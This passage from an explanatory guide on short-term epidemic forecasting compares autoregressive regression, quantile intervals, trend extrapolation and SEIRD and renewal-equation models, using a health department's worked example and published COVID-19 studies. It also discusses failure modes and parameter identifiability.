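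There are other ways to keep the weights current. Oliveira and Moral (2021), in *Global short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases*, let the weight on past cases change over time as part of the model, and reported highly accurate forecasts up to seven days ahead. For seasonal diseases, Delphi did best with a training window of about four weeks on either side of the current date, taken from this season and earlier ones. A December forecast then uses data from previous Decembers, which isn't available for a new disease.

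Many forecasters also penalise large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. McDonald and colleagues found that such a penalty generally did not help, probably because they had thousands of examples and at most six predictors. Someone fitting a model to a single region would have more reason to use a penalty.

### One equation per horizon, or one step repeated

To forecast four weeks ahead, the department can use the one-week equation four times, treating each forecast as data for the next. The forecast of 191 for next week gives 1.6 × 191 − 0.5 × 160 = 226 for the week after.

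| Weeks ahead | No change | Straight line | Regression, repeated | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 190 | 191 | 197 |
| 2 | 160 | 220 | 226 | 242 |
| 3 | 160 | 250 | 265 | 298 |
| 4 | 160 | 280 | 312 | 367 |

This is how traditional autoregressive models work. A recent example is *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework that uses wastewater measurements to help forecast hospital admissions. The forecaster needs to fit only one equation and can use very recent data. But the effect of a small error in a weight grows with each repetition. If the right weight on this week's average were 1.5 instead of 1.6, the one-week forecast would be 175 instead of 191, and the four-week forecast would be 188 instead of 312.

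McDonald and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each horizon. The two-week equation is fitted directly to what cases did two weeks later, so if growth has usually faded by then, its weights will reflect that. But an equation for 21 days ahead can be fitted only to starting points at least 21 days old, because the outcome has to be known. Adding the 21-day window and the 14-day lag, they needed 56 days of data for it. Separate equations can also give inconsistent forecasts, such as 220 for day 14 and 205 for day 15 when nothing in the data suggests a sudden drop.

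Extra predictors strengthen the case for separate equations. McDonald and colleagues tested five: three measures of doctor visits from insurance claims, a survey asking whether people knew someone who was ill, and Google searches about losing smell or taste. Each improved the plain regression modestly on average. The improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced an indicator with random values from its own history, so it came from the information in the indicator. But a repeated one-week equation that includes searches needs a forecast of next week's searches to forecast cases in the second week. In the guide to its forecasting software, CMU Delphi mentions forecasting cases and the extra predictor together as a remedy, but warns that this may make the case forecasts less accurate. *EpiFlow* uses a joint model of this type.

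### Adding the intervals

McDonald and colleagues used quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each quantile by penalising outcomes above and below the line differently. Ordinary regression fits only one line, through the middle of the data. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 9 points for an outcome 10 cases above the line and 1 point for an outcome 10 cases below it. Minimising the total penalty therefore places the line so that about a tenth of past outcomes lie above it. Summed over all the quantiles, these penalties equal the weighted interval score up to a constant factor, so fitting the model minimises the score that researchers later use to judge it.

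Each quantile has its own equation, so the lines can cross, and the forecast for the 75% quantile can come out below the median. McDonald and colleagues sorted the seven forecasts into order. Estimating the outer quantiles takes a lot of data. About 160 of their 6,426 examples lie below the 2.5% line, but with 21 examples from one region, there might be one or none.

A forecaster with a single region can build intervals from past errors instead. Krymova and colleagues divided each past error by the square root of its forecast, reasoning that random variation in a count grows with the square root of its size. They then took quantiles of these scaled errors over roughly the previous 40 days. Suppose the department's forecast is 190 and 80% of its scaled errors lay between −2 and 2.5. The square root of 190 is about 13.8, so the 80% interval is 162 to 224. *EpiFlow* describes a more conventional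 method that assumes errors follow a normal distribution. This makes every interval symmetrical, although cases can usually exceed a forecast by more than they can fall short of it.

### Accuracy against more elaborate models

The plain regression and all five versions with an extra predictor beat the flat baseline on average, by modest margins. When a reviewer asked McDonald and colleagues why they had not built their study around a transmission model such as SIR, they refitted their models to whole states and compared them with the forecasts teams had sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

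The simple regression was competitive with the hub's top models and beat the hub's ensemble at the shorter horizons. McDonald and colleagues credit four choices: the quantile penalty, the 21-day window, pooling, and using rates instead of counts. They used only the data available on each forecast date, so later corrections gave them no advantage. But they designed the model after the period was over, while the hub's teams had to forecast live, during changes in testing and behaviour whose outcome nobody knew.

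Small and Bickel (2022), in *Model Complexity and Accuracy*, reached a similar result with a two-equation model specified by simple linear regression. Compared with the models that teams submitted to the CDC, it was about as accurate as the highly publicised ones and had some of the best-calibrated forecasts, meaning that outcomes fell inside its intervals about as often as they should. Their department at UT Austin wrote in a notice, also titled *Model Complexity and Accuracy*, that the simple model had outperformed most of the complex ones. Small and Bickel claim only comparable accuracy in their abstract, which is the safer reading.

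### Models that extend only the trend

Krymova and colleagues wanted one method that would work for nearly 200 countries, many with irregular reporting, so they put most of their effort into measuring the current trend. They split each daily series into a slowly changing trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder, using overlapping six-week windows so that the weekly pattern could change. They moved outliers such as backlogs back into earlier days, estimated the trend again and extended its latest slope for a week.

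In a comparison of seven methods across 31 European countries from April to December 2021, the regression method had the best average WIS in 8 countries, ahead of the European hub's ensemble, and was among the top three in 25. It also had a lower mean error than the flat baseline in 72 of 80 countries with fairly regular reporting, with a 25% improvement for the United States. Among the roughly 100 countries with patchier data or very few cases, it did better in only 42. The method beat the baseline only when the trend was rising or falling by more than about 3%, because on a plateau there is no slope to extend and the baseline is already right.

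*COVIDNearTerm* (Olshen, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) is even simpler. It forecasts the number of Covid-19 patients in hospital by assuming that each day's number is a multiple of the previous day's plus a random error. It estimates the multiple from the last 14 days, simulates 1,000 paths day by day, and takes the median as the forecast. Planners can also use the paths to estimate the chance of needing more than a given number of beds. For example, if 150 of the 1,000 paths rise above 100 patients at some point in the next fortnight, the chance of needing more than 100 beds is 15%.

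Olshen and colleagues noticed that trends in hospital numbers tended to reverse, perhaps because people become more careful as numbers rise and less careful as they fall. They therefore used past data to estimate how far to move the multiple towards 1, and this adjustment improved the forecasts. The department's rise from 100 to 160 over two weeks is a daily multiple of about 1.034. Continuing at that rate for another two weeks would give 256 cases a day, while moving the multiple halfway to 1 would give 203.

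For six counties around San Francisco between mid-2020 and May 2021, COVIDNearTerm's median error two weeks ahead ranged from 16% to 36% across the counties. The ensemble in California's official forecasting tool, made up mostly of SEIR-type models, had errors of 30% to 59% on the same dates. Four weeks ahead, COVIDNearTerm's errors were 34% to 54%. It matched or beat every individual model in the tool in 10 of 18 comparisons and never ranked below third.

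The comparison makes the regression look somewhat better than it is. Olshen and colleagues chose the 14-day window after seeing how different windows performed on the same period. They also used data downloaded in May 2021, after the other models had made their forecasts. The number of patients in hospital is also easier to forecast than new cases, because most of today's patients were there yesterday, so the total cannot change very fast.

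### How the forecasts go wrong

Turning points cause the most visible errors. Suppose the department's average falls from this week's 160 to 150, 120 and then 90, and the department keeps using weights of 1.6 and −0.5.

| Week | Forecast made a week earlier | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 150 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 |
| 3 | 117 | 90 |

Every forecast is too high. After the first fall, the equation still forecasts a rise from 150 to 160, because the level weight of 1.1 outweighs the small negative trend. On a chart, the forecasts look like the actual curve shifted to the right. McDonald and colleagues' models also lagged this way. In their forecast of 15 October 2020 for the region around New York City, just before its second wave, the median was clearly below what followed, although the 50% interval contained it. Compared with the flat baseline, the plain regression did well when cases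 were rising and less well when they were falling. Of the five extra predictors, only Google searches improved the forecasts on average while cases were rising.

A trend method can be wrong even when it measures the trend well. In Ireland's second wave, the model used by Krymova and colleagues forecast seven more days of growth when the government decided on a lockdown on 21 October 2020. Cases started to fall almost the next day, and by 25 October the reproduction number was clearly below 1. They note that four days was too short for the lockdown to have caused this. People had probably changed their behaviour already, and no regression on past cases could have accounted for that before it affected the counts.

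Turning points cause larger errors at longer horizons. The Ontario study tested ARIMA, a standard family of autoregressive models usually fitted to changes in case counts instead of the counts themselves. ARIMA adapted quickly once a new direction was clear in the data, but its errors grew sharply with the horizon. Methods that combine many decision trees reacted more slowly but were steadier at longer horizons. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) found a similar split two and three weeks ahead, where an ARIMA model with extra predictors did better between waves and a tree-based method did better during them.

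Unstable weights are harder to notice because they may not affect the forecast at first. When growth has been steady, last week's average is nearly a fixed fraction of this week's, so many pairs of weights fit equally well. For the department, weights of 1.6 and −0.5 give a forecast of 191, while a single weight of 1.2 on this week's average gives 192. If the average then drops from 160 to 120, the pair gives 112 and the single weight gives 144. Data from before the turning point could not show which was right. Two signs of unstable weights are large changes in the weights from one refit to the next and sharp moves in the forecast on days when the case count barely changed.

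*An Interpretable Hybrid Predictive Model of COVID-19 Cases* (2022) shows how large these changes can be. Zhang, Tang and Yu fitted an equation with seven daily lags to three California counties, each over a different period of about three months. The weight on cases four days earlier was 0.18 in Los Angeles, 0.12 in San Diego and −0.17 in Riverside. The weight on the previous day's cases also changed sign between counties.

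Forecasts grow explosively when the weights add up to more than 1. With weights of 1.6 and −0.5 (sum 1.1), repeated forecasts end up growing about 17% a week indefinitely. After 26 weeks the department would expect about 10,700 cases a day. If it serves a million people and testing finds a quarter of infections, that implies nearly two million infections by then. Raising the weight of 1.6 to 1.7 almost doubles the growth rate, to 32% a week. On a chart, the forecast steepens and the upper limit of its interval goes off the scale. Adding up the weights before publishing catches most such cases in a two-lag model, and pulling the trend towards no change, as Olshen and colleagues did, makes them rarer.

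Forecast intervals are too narrow when the forecaster bases them on how well the model fitted its training data, because they leave out the errors that arise when the epidemic changes after the fit. In his lecture, McDonald forecast Covid-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, once a week from April 2021 to February 2023, and took the intervals from the errors of the fit. His 80% intervals contained the outcome only 43% of the time. For a more flexible tree-based model the figure was 9%, because the model had fitted its training data too closely and so its errors there were tiny. The department would notice this problem only by keeping its old forecasts and counting how often the actual figure fell outside the interval.

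### Whether the weights describe causes

The weights depend on what else is in the model, which is a reason to doubt that they describe the disease itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that the weights can help explain how the disease spreads and help officials plan measures such as social distancing. Beside the plain regression, they fitted a combined model that adds a neural network to the same lags. In Los Angeles, the plain regression put a weight of 0.65 on cases seven days earlier and −0.12 on the previous day's cases. In the combined model, these weights became −0.11 and 0.70. They reasonably explain that the network takes over the longer-term pattern, but the virus spread in the same way whichever model they fitted.

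The department's equation has the same problem. Its weight on last week's cases is −0.5 because, for a given count this week, a higher count last week means a smaller recent rise, not because those cases prevent later ones. Similarly, the weight of 1.6 on this week's cases is not the number of new cases that each one causes. If a laboratory backlog adds 50 a day to this week's average, the forecast rises by 80, though nobody else has caught the virus. The regression uses reported cases as a sign of infections that have already happened, much as a doctor uses a temperature reading as a sign of illness.

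A regression can forecast accurately even if its weights don't describe causes, as long as the relationship between past and future counts holds. An intervention may break that relationship. In *COVID-19 short-term forecasts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) warned that successful mitigation would invalidate their trend extrapolations. The Cleveland Fed's *Two COVID-19 Modeling Approaches* (2021) recommends curve fitting for estimating infections and deaths in the coming weeks, but not for assessing the effect of policies not yet in place.

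## Building an SEIRD forecast

With an SEIRD model, the forecaster calculates infections first and then works out how many of them the department will report.

### The five equations

Everyone in a region of N people is in one of five compartments: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I), recovered (Rec) or dead (D). The abbreviation Rec leaves the letter R free for the reproduction number. Five equations update the compartments once a day:

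S(t+1) = S(t) − beta × I(t) × S(t) ÷ N

E(t+1) = E(t) + beta × I(t) × S(t) ÷ N − sigma × E(t)

I(t+1) = I(t) + sigma × E(t) − gamma × I(t)

Rec(t+1) = Rec(t) + (1 − f) × gamma × I(t)

D(t+1) = D(t) + f × gamma × I(t)

The term beta × I × S ÷ N is the day's new infections. Beta is the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if everyone were susceptible. It multiplies the person's daily contacts by the chance that a contact passes on the virus. Multiplying by S ÷ N accounts for the contacts who can't catch it.

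Sigma is the share of exposed people who become infectious each day, so a sigma of 0.2 means the exposed stage lasts five days on average. Gamma is the share of infectious people who stop being infectious each day, and f is the share of them who die rather than recover. Some published versions have separate rates for recovery and death, so their gamma covers only recovery and is slightly smaller.

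Epidemiologists usually write these equations in continuous time, so daily steps are an approximation. Absil, Diao and Diallo (2021), in *Assessment of COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts from a simplified SIR model*, compared daily steps with a finer method. The finer method usually forecast slightly better but took more than four times as long to run.

The model is simple enough to run by hand. Suppose the department's region has a million people, with beta 0.2, sigma 0.2 and gamma 0.1. A reasonable value for f is 0.5%, which is about the figure *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives for Covid-19 infections in the United States. The run starts with 3,200 people in E, 4,100 in I and everyone else susceptible. These starting numbers are chosen for convenience, and finding real ones is a separate problem.

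| Day | S | E | I | Recovered | Dead | New infections | Leaving E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 992,700 | 3,200 | 4,100 | 0 | 0 | 814 | 640 |
| 1 | 991,886 | 3,374 | 4,330 | 408 | 2 | 859 | 675 |
| 2 | 991,027 | 3,558 | 4,572 | 839 | 4 | 906 | 712 |
| 3 | 990,121 | 3,752 | 4,827 | 1,294 | 6 | 956 | 750 |

On day 0, the 4,100 infectious people would infect 820 others if everyone were susceptible. Only 99.27% are, so they infect 814. A fifth of the exposed, 640 people, become infectious. A tenth of the infectious, 410 people, leave I, and two of them die. New infections outnumber the people leaving E because those now leaving caught the virus several days ago, when the epidemic was smaller.

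### Linking the model to reported cases and deaths

None of the five compartments is a count of reported cases, so a forecast needs a sixth equation. A common choice treats reported cases as a share, rho, of the people leaving E, with a delay of d days for testing and publication:

reported cases(t+d) = rho × sigma × E(t)

With rho at 25%, the run above produces 160, 169, 178 and 188 reported cases. If the delay is four days, the department publishes those figures on days 4 to 7, so the forecaster has to run the model forward four days to reach the present.

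In *Identification and estimation of the SEIRD epidemic model for COVID-19*, Korolev (2020) assumed instead that people are tested while they are in the infectious compartment (I). Korolev also simulated data in which people were counted as cases when they left the exposed compartment (E), then fitted the original model to those data. The estimates of R0 did not change noticeably.

A more serious mistake is to treat reported cases as I. Fintzi, Wakefield and Minin (2020), in *A Linear Noise Approximation for Stochastic Epidemic Models*, call this an unfortunately common error. On day 0, 4,100 people are infectious, but only 640 are newly infectious. If 400 people enter I and 400 leave it on the same day, I does not change, but the department may still report 100 new cases.

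Deaths provide a second series, f × gamma × I a day, or about two a day in this run. They need a delay too, because people often die some time after they stop being infectious. Fitting deaths as well as cases still cannot establish how large the epidemic is. Korolev simulated two epidemics with an R0 of 5. In the first, 20% of infections were reported and 1% of infected people died. The second started with twice as many infected people and had half the reporting and fatality rates. For 60 days, the reported cases and deaths were indistinguishable, but the first epidemic eventually killed about twice as many people.

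The department has the same problem. Its 160 cases and two deaths a day fit a rho of 25% and an f of 0.5%, but they fit a rho of 12.5% and an f of 0.25% equally well, with twice as many people in E and I. Random testing of the population could show which pair is right.

The equations produce a single path, so the forecaster has to add uncertainty. Fintzi and colleagues treat each reported count as a random draw with average m, which is rho times the true number of new infections, and variance m + m² ÷ φ. A smaller φ means noisier reporting. If m is 160 and φ is 20, the standard deviation is 38 cases, compared with about 13 if cases were reported independently of one another. Chance also affects who infects whom, and Fintzi and colleagues note that models without this randomness understate the uncertainty. A forecaster can run the model many times with random transmission, random reporting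 and a range of plausible rates, then calculate quantiles from the results.

### R0

An infectious person infects beta others a day when everyone is susceptible. After one day there is a 90% chance that the person is still infectious, after two days 81%, and so on. The expected total is

R0 = beta × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = beta ÷ gamma = 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2

R equals beta × S ÷ (gamma × N), so it falls as people become immune. With these rates, it reaches 1 when half the population is still susceptible, and new infections then stop growing. Sigma does not appear in the formula because a longer exposed stage slows the epidemic without changing how many people each person infects.

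### Why the model behaves like a regression

Over a few weeks, the susceptible share s = S ÷ N often hardly changes. If it is treated as fixed, the equations for E and I become

E(t+1) = (1 − sigma) × E(t) + beta × s × I(t)

I(t) = (1 − gamma) × I(t−1) + sigma × E(t−1)

The forecaster never observes I, but can eliminate it. By the first equation, beta × s × I(t) equals E(t+1) − (1 − sigma) × E(t), and the same holds a day earlier. Multiplying the second equation by beta × s and substituting both expressions gives

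E(t+1) − (1 − sigma) × E(t) = (1 − gamma) × [E(t) − (1 − sigma) × E(t−1)] + beta × s × sigma × E(t−1)

Reported cases c are a fixed multiple of E, so they obey the same equation. After collecting terms,

c(t+1) = (2 − sigma − gamma) × c(t) − [(1 − sigma)(1 − gamma) − beta × s × sigma] × c(t−1)

This is an autoregressive model with two daily lags. With the rates above and s close to 1, it is

c(t+1) = 1.7 × c(t) − 0.68 × c(t−1)

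From day 0 and day 1 of the hand run, the formula gives 1.7 × 168.7 − 0.68 × 160 = 178.0 for day 2, compared with 177.9 from the full model. In the long run, cases grow by a constant daily factor g that satisfies g² = 1.7g − 0.68. The larger solution is g = 1.056, so cases grow by 5.6% a day and double in about 13 days.

The main difference from an ordinary regression is that the forecaster can't choose the weights freely. If the forecaster takes sigma and gamma from clinical studies, the first weight must be 1.7, and only beta × s needs estimating. This helps the department because its three averages are too few to estimate two weights. The department's latest weekly growth of 23% corresponds to a beta of about 0.15.

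With that beta, the equation in weekly terms puts a weight of 1.29 on this week's average and −0.07 on last week's. It forecasts 197 for next week, the same as constant percentage growth would give. The regression's illustrative weights were 1.6 and −0.5, so it would respond more to a sudden change in last week's trend. In the SEIRD model, the trend enters through beta, which stays fixed until the forecaster re-estimates it.

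Rho and f do not appear in the two-lag equation. If the department believes it reports 25% of infections when it actually reports 12.5%, its forecast for the next two weeks will barely change, as long as the share stays constant.

Random errors in the latest count matter more. If the department feeds its last two daily counts into the equation with beta 0.2, and the latest is 10 too high, the forecast for two weeks ahead is 55 too high, on a base of 344. Forecasters therefore fit the model to several weeks of data instead of starting it from the last two counts.

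The same algebra links R to growth. If cases grow by a share g each day,

R = (1 + g ÷ sigma) × (1 + g ÷ gamma)

Korolev used three sets of durations: fast (3 days exposed, 5 infectious), medium (4 and 10) and slow (5 and 18). The department's growth of 3% a day implies an R of 1.25, 1.46 or 1.77, depending on which set is right. Korolev's estimates of R0 for the United States ranged from under 5 to around 17 depending on the durations, although the models fitted the data almost equally well. A forecaster who gets the durations wrong can still forecast next week's cases, but would misjudge how much immunity it takes to stop the epidemic.

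### How immunity bends the curve

The two-lag equation fails once s falls appreciably. The table compares it with the full model in two epidemics, both with beta 0.2 in a region of a million people. The first is the hand run, which starts at 160 reported cases a day, and the second starts with ten times as many people in E and I.

| Weeks ahead | Two-lag, from 160 | SEIRD, from 160 | Two-lag, from 1,600 | SEIRD, from 1,600 |
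|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 344 | 335 | 3,440 | 2,670 |
| 4 | 739 | 678 | 7,390 | 3,410 |
| 8 | 3,410 | 2,080 | 34,100 | 1,950 |

In the smaller epidemic, immunity lowers the forecast by 3% after two weeks, 8% after four and 39% after eight. In the larger one, immunity already lowers the forecast by 22% after two weeks. By week eight, the two-lag equation implies an implausibly high 136,000 or so infections a day among a million people.

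The choice of which quantity to compare with the data also affects the timing. In the larger epidemic, new infections peak on day 26, the daily number of people leaving E peaks on day 31, and the number infectious peaks on day 39. Fitting I to daily cases would therefore make the timing wrong by about a week.

The department's own epidemic is growing more slowly. With beta 0.15, the SEIRD model forecasts 195, 238, 288 and 347 cases a day for the next four weeks. The last figure is 6% below the constant-growth forecast, a much smaller gap than the one between the constant-growth and straight-line forecasts. At this point, how the department extends the trend matters more than immunity does.

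A peak is hard to forecast because early data determine only the product of beta and s. A beta of 0.2 with everyone susceptible and a beta of 0.25 with 80% susceptible produce the same early growth. In the second case, each new infection uses up a larger share of the remaining susceptible people, so growth slows sooner. Absil and colleagues explain that a forecaster who overestimates beta before the peak will therefore underestimate s and predict a peak that is too early and too low. Underestimating beta has the opposite effect.

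A model trained on three weeks of hospital data around Belgium's first peak in 2020 forecast the next two months with an average error under 4%. It did worse when trained on data from the rise. The accurate forecast does not show that immunity ended the wave, because Belgium was in lockdown and the model could represent the lockdown's effect as a small pool of susceptible people.

Some evidence from simulations suggests that transmission models perform relatively better as the forecast horizon lengthens. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025) tested 14 models on 324 simulated epidemics. When the horizon increased from 7 to 14 days, all the autoregressive models fell in the rankings and all the transmission models rose. But a transmission simulator generated the epidemics, which may have favoured models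 of the same kind.

### The renewal equation

Forecasters can also model transmission without compartments. The renewal equation calculates today's new infections from earlier ones:

new infections today = R × (g1 × infections 1 day ago + g2 × infections 2 days ago + …)

The weights g1, g2 and so on add up to 1 and describe the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. For example, g5 is the share of those infections that happen five days after the person's own infection.

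An SEIRD model also implies a generation interval. In the hand run, a person infected today is in E tomorrow and has a 20% chance of being in I the day after. An infectious person infects 0.2 others a day, so the expected number infected on day two is 0.04. Dividing by the two people that person is expected to infect in total gives g2 = 2%. The next two weights are 3.4% and 4.3%, and the average interval is 15 days.

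Champredon, Dushoff and Earn (2018), in *Equivalence of the Erlang-Distributed SEIR Epidemic Model and the Renewal Equation*, proved that the two approaches produce the same epidemic when the renewal equation uses the generation interval implied by the compartments and R falls as people become immune. Their simulations of both also produced matching curves. More generally, *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) treats a very large family of compartmental models as special cases of the renewal equation.

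Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers*, proved that the R in the renewal equation equals the R in a mechanistic model, beta × S ÷ (gamma × N), provided that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A forecaster who picks a generation interval is therefore also making assumptions about how long people stay exposed and infectious.

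*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) used an average interval of 4.2 days. That interval would give the department an R of about 1.1, compared with 1.5 using the hand run's 15 days.

Champredon and colleagues recommend compartmental models for studying an intervention such as vaccinating one group, because the modeller can see how many people are in each state. The renewal equation is simpler if the aim is only to forecast new infections, and its data may be easier to get. Contact tracers can record the time between symptoms starting in one person and in someone they infect, which is often close to the generation interval that the equation uses. Compartmental models instead need the exposed and infectious periods, which take clinical studies to measure.

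Two widely used packages forecast this way. EpiEstim estimates R over a recent window and, in the setup Banholzer and colleagues describe, treats cases as infections shifted by a fixed number of days. EpiNow2 adds variable delays and weekday effects, lets R drift over time and can allow for falling susceptibility.

In *COVID-19*, Zhao, Merchant and colleagues, mostly at Texas A&M University, made a simple forecast of this type in 2020. They estimated R from the last seven days of Texas cases and projected three weeks ahead with R unchanged, 5% higher and 5% lower. With their short interval of about four days between successive generations of cases, a 5% change in R changes cases after three weeks by roughly 30%. The projection with R unchanged matched the data in April. The lower one fitted best in August, after a mask mandate, and the higher one fitted best in October. In a smaller area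 around the university, the forecast missed the rise in late August, when thousands of students moved back.

### Assumptions that real epidemics break

The basic SEIRD model assumes even mixing, meaning that an infectious person is equally likely to meet any resident. But people mostly meet others of similar age or in the same household, school or town. Uneven mixing matters most for immunity. If the department's 160 daily cases all came from one town of 100,000 people who rarely meet anyone else, the infected share of the town would be ten times that of the whole region, and cases would follow the larger epidemic in the table, divided by ten. With beta 0.2, cases would reach 267 a day after two weeks instead of 335, and 341 after four weeks instead of 678. Modellers can divide the population by age or area, but they then need data on who meets whom.

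The rates also change over time. Beta changes whenever people change their behaviour, so much of the work in using these models is adjusting it during the run. Rho and f change too. Goldwasser cites global estimates of the share of reported cases that end in death: 3.6% for the original Covid-19 virus, 2.0% for the Delta variant and 0.7% for Omicron. That share depends on both f and rho, so a forecaster who kept the original ratio of deaths to cases would have predicted about five times as many Omicron deaths as occurred.

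The third assumption is that people leave each stage at a constant rate, regardless of how long they have been there. If a tenth of infectious people leave I every day, the time spent in I follows a geometric distribution, the daily-step counterpart of the exponential. About 35% of people are still infectious after 10 days and 12% after 20. Krylova and Earn (2013), in *Effects of the infectious period distribution on predicted transitions*, point out that real durations cluster more closely around the average. A common remedy is to split I into several sub-stages that people pass through in turn. With four sub-stages, each with a 40% daily chance of leaving, the average is still 10 days, but fewer than 2% of people are infectious after 20.

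The shape of these distributions changes R even when growth stays the same. Champredon and colleagues show that if everyone were exposed for exactly five days and infectious for exactly ten, the generation interval would be spread evenly between 5 and 15 days. Growth of 5.6% a day would then mean an R of about 1.7 instead of 2.

Researchers disagree about how much the details of the stages matter. *A new formulation of compartmental epidemic modelling for arbitrary distributions* (2020) reports that the classical SEIR model described simulated outbreaks poorly when stage durations were not exponentially distributed. *Modeling complex systems* (2021) argues that the exposed stage is unnecessary, because an SIR model with the same early growth and R0 can replace any SEIR model, and the remaining differences in timing are smaller than other errors. The second view is more persuasive for a forecast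 of the next few weeks while growth is steady, because the data already show the growth rate. It is less persuasive once officials intervene, since *Dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics* warns that models with exponentially distributed stage durations overestimate the benefit of quarantine and underestimate the importance of detecting cases early.

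## Setting the starting values of an SEIRD model

An SEIRD forecast needs a starting number of people in each compartment and values for beta, sigma, gamma, f and rho. The department observes only reported cases and deaths, so it has to estimate or assume the rest.

| Quantity | What the department has to go on |
|---|---|
| S | The population minus everyone infected so far, most of whom never took a test |
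| E | Almost nothing, because tests will find these people only in the coming days |
| I | Recent reported cases, divided by an uncertain rho |
| Recovered | Older reported cases, also divided by rho |
| D | Reported deaths |
| sigma and gamma | Clinical studies of how long each stage lasts |
| beta | The growth in cases, once sigma and gamma are fixed |
| f and rho | Deaths and cases together, which give the ratio of f to rho but neither value |

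The regression starts from the last two averages, 130 and 160, which the department already has. A backlog distorts them for a few weeks at most, but if an SEIRD forecaster sets S, the number of susceptible people, too high, the error may not show in the case counts for months.

### Different epidemics with the same early counts

Suppose cases are growing by 5% a day. Clinicians agree that the exposed stage lasts five days (sigma = 0.2) but disagree about whether people are then infectious for ten days or five. The formula linking R to growth gives R = (1 + 0.05 ÷ 0.2) × (1 + 0.05 ÷ 0.1) = 1.875 for ten days, and R = 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56 for five.

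| | Infectious for ten days | Infectious for five days |
|---|---|---|
| gamma | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| beta | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| R0 | 1.875 | 1.56 |
| Share infected when growth ends | 47% | 36% |

In a region of a million people, these epidemics have the same early case counts but differ by more than 100,000 infections by the time growth ends. The counts diverge slowly. When 10% of the region has been infected, cases would be growing by about 4.0% a day in the first epidemic and 3.7% in the second, and a small change in testing could hide that difference.

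Uncertainty about rho has a similar effect. If a region of a million people has reported 10,000 cases, 2% of its population has been infected if tests found half of the infections, and 10% if they found a tenth. If the region now reports 160 cases a day, growing by 5% a day, there are 320 infections a day in the first scenario and 1,600 in the second. Four more weeks of growth at that rate would infect about 2% of the remaining susceptible people in the first scenario and about 10% in the second. The second forecast would be roughly a tenth lower than the first after four weeks, and the gap would keep widening.

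Korolev found much larger gaps in long-run forecasts for California in 2020. A model that began with one exposed person implied that about 50,000 people were carrying the virus on 22 March and that more than 150,000 would eventually die. A model that began with 30 exposed people fitted the same data equally well but implied 1.6 million carriers and fewer than 5,000 deaths. Under the assumption that tests had found every infection, the model fitted the data poorly and predicted more than 600,000 deaths.

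### What the data can determine

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. It is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data could determine it, and practically identifiable if the short, noisy series that forecasters have are enough.

Even perfect observations of the number infectious cannot uniquely determine an SEIR model's parameters. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) proved in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that swapping sigma and gamma, and adjusting S and E to match, leaves the infectious series unchanged. The two-lag equation for reported cases has the same symmetry, since its first weight, 2 − sigma − gamma, does not change when the two rates are swapped.

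To test how much this matters, they generated 50 days of data with a sigma of 0.3 and a gamma of 0.1, then ran a standard fitting routine from a million initial guesses. About 80% of the guesses led to the reversed pair, including many that were close to the right one. The reversed pair needed three times as many susceptible people as the true pair, or 210% of the population, so a forecaster could have ruled it out. But when the true sigma is smaller than gamma, the reversed pair needs fewer susceptible people and may look reasonable. Fitting the sum and the product of the two rates, instead of the rates themselves, removed the problem in their test, but a forecaster still needs clinical evidence to tell which rate is which.

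Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen show that if rho is also unknown, the data cannot determine any of the starting values. The data can still determine the current R, but not R0, which depends on how many people were susceptible. The proof relies on perfect data, which would show even the slightest change in the growth rate. During steady exponential growth, the growth rate barely changes, so it is the only usable number in the data. This is why 5% growth fitted two values of R in the example above.

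More kinds of data would help. *A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability* (Piazzola, Tamellini and Tempone, 2020) showed that an SEIRD model with a constant beta is structurally identifiable from counts of the infectious, the recovered and the dead, but the department has a reliable count only of the dead. Another option is to fix some values from outside sources. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) reports that the SEIR model becomes identifiable once the initial number of susceptible people is fixed or confined to a narrow range. *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (2021) also had to fix several parameters for a variant of SEIRD with asymptomatic cases.

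Noise makes the problem worse, even in the simpler SIR model, which is structurally identifiable. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic in a population of ten million with a beta of 0.21 and a gamma of 0.07, so that R0 was 3. They added noise to the daily infections 1,000 times and fitted the model each time. The fits determined the difference between beta and gamma well, but not their separate values, and the estimates of R0 ran from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had been infected. The noise was heavy, however, with a standard deviation of about 31,600 infections a day, roughly twice the true number on day 80.

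They show mathematically that the difficulty would remain with less noise. Raising both rates by 0.007 lowers R0 from 3.0 to 2.8. By day 80, when about 1% of the population has been infected, this changes the total infected by about 0.04% of the population. A 3% lower reporting share would hide the change completely.

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose putting such uncertainty on one scale by taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a confidence interval's upper end to its lower end. An interval for gamma of 0.05 to 0.2, for example, spans a factor of four and scores 0.6, while a tenfold range scores 1. In their simulations, scores generally fell when the model was fitted to more days of data and tended to rise when more parameters were estimated at once. Parameters tied to hidden compartments stayed the most uncertain, and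 observing the infectious and recovered directly greatly reduced uncertainty. A low score does not show that the interval contains the true value, so a fit with the wrong pair of rates can still score low.

### Running forward from one case, fitting or using priors

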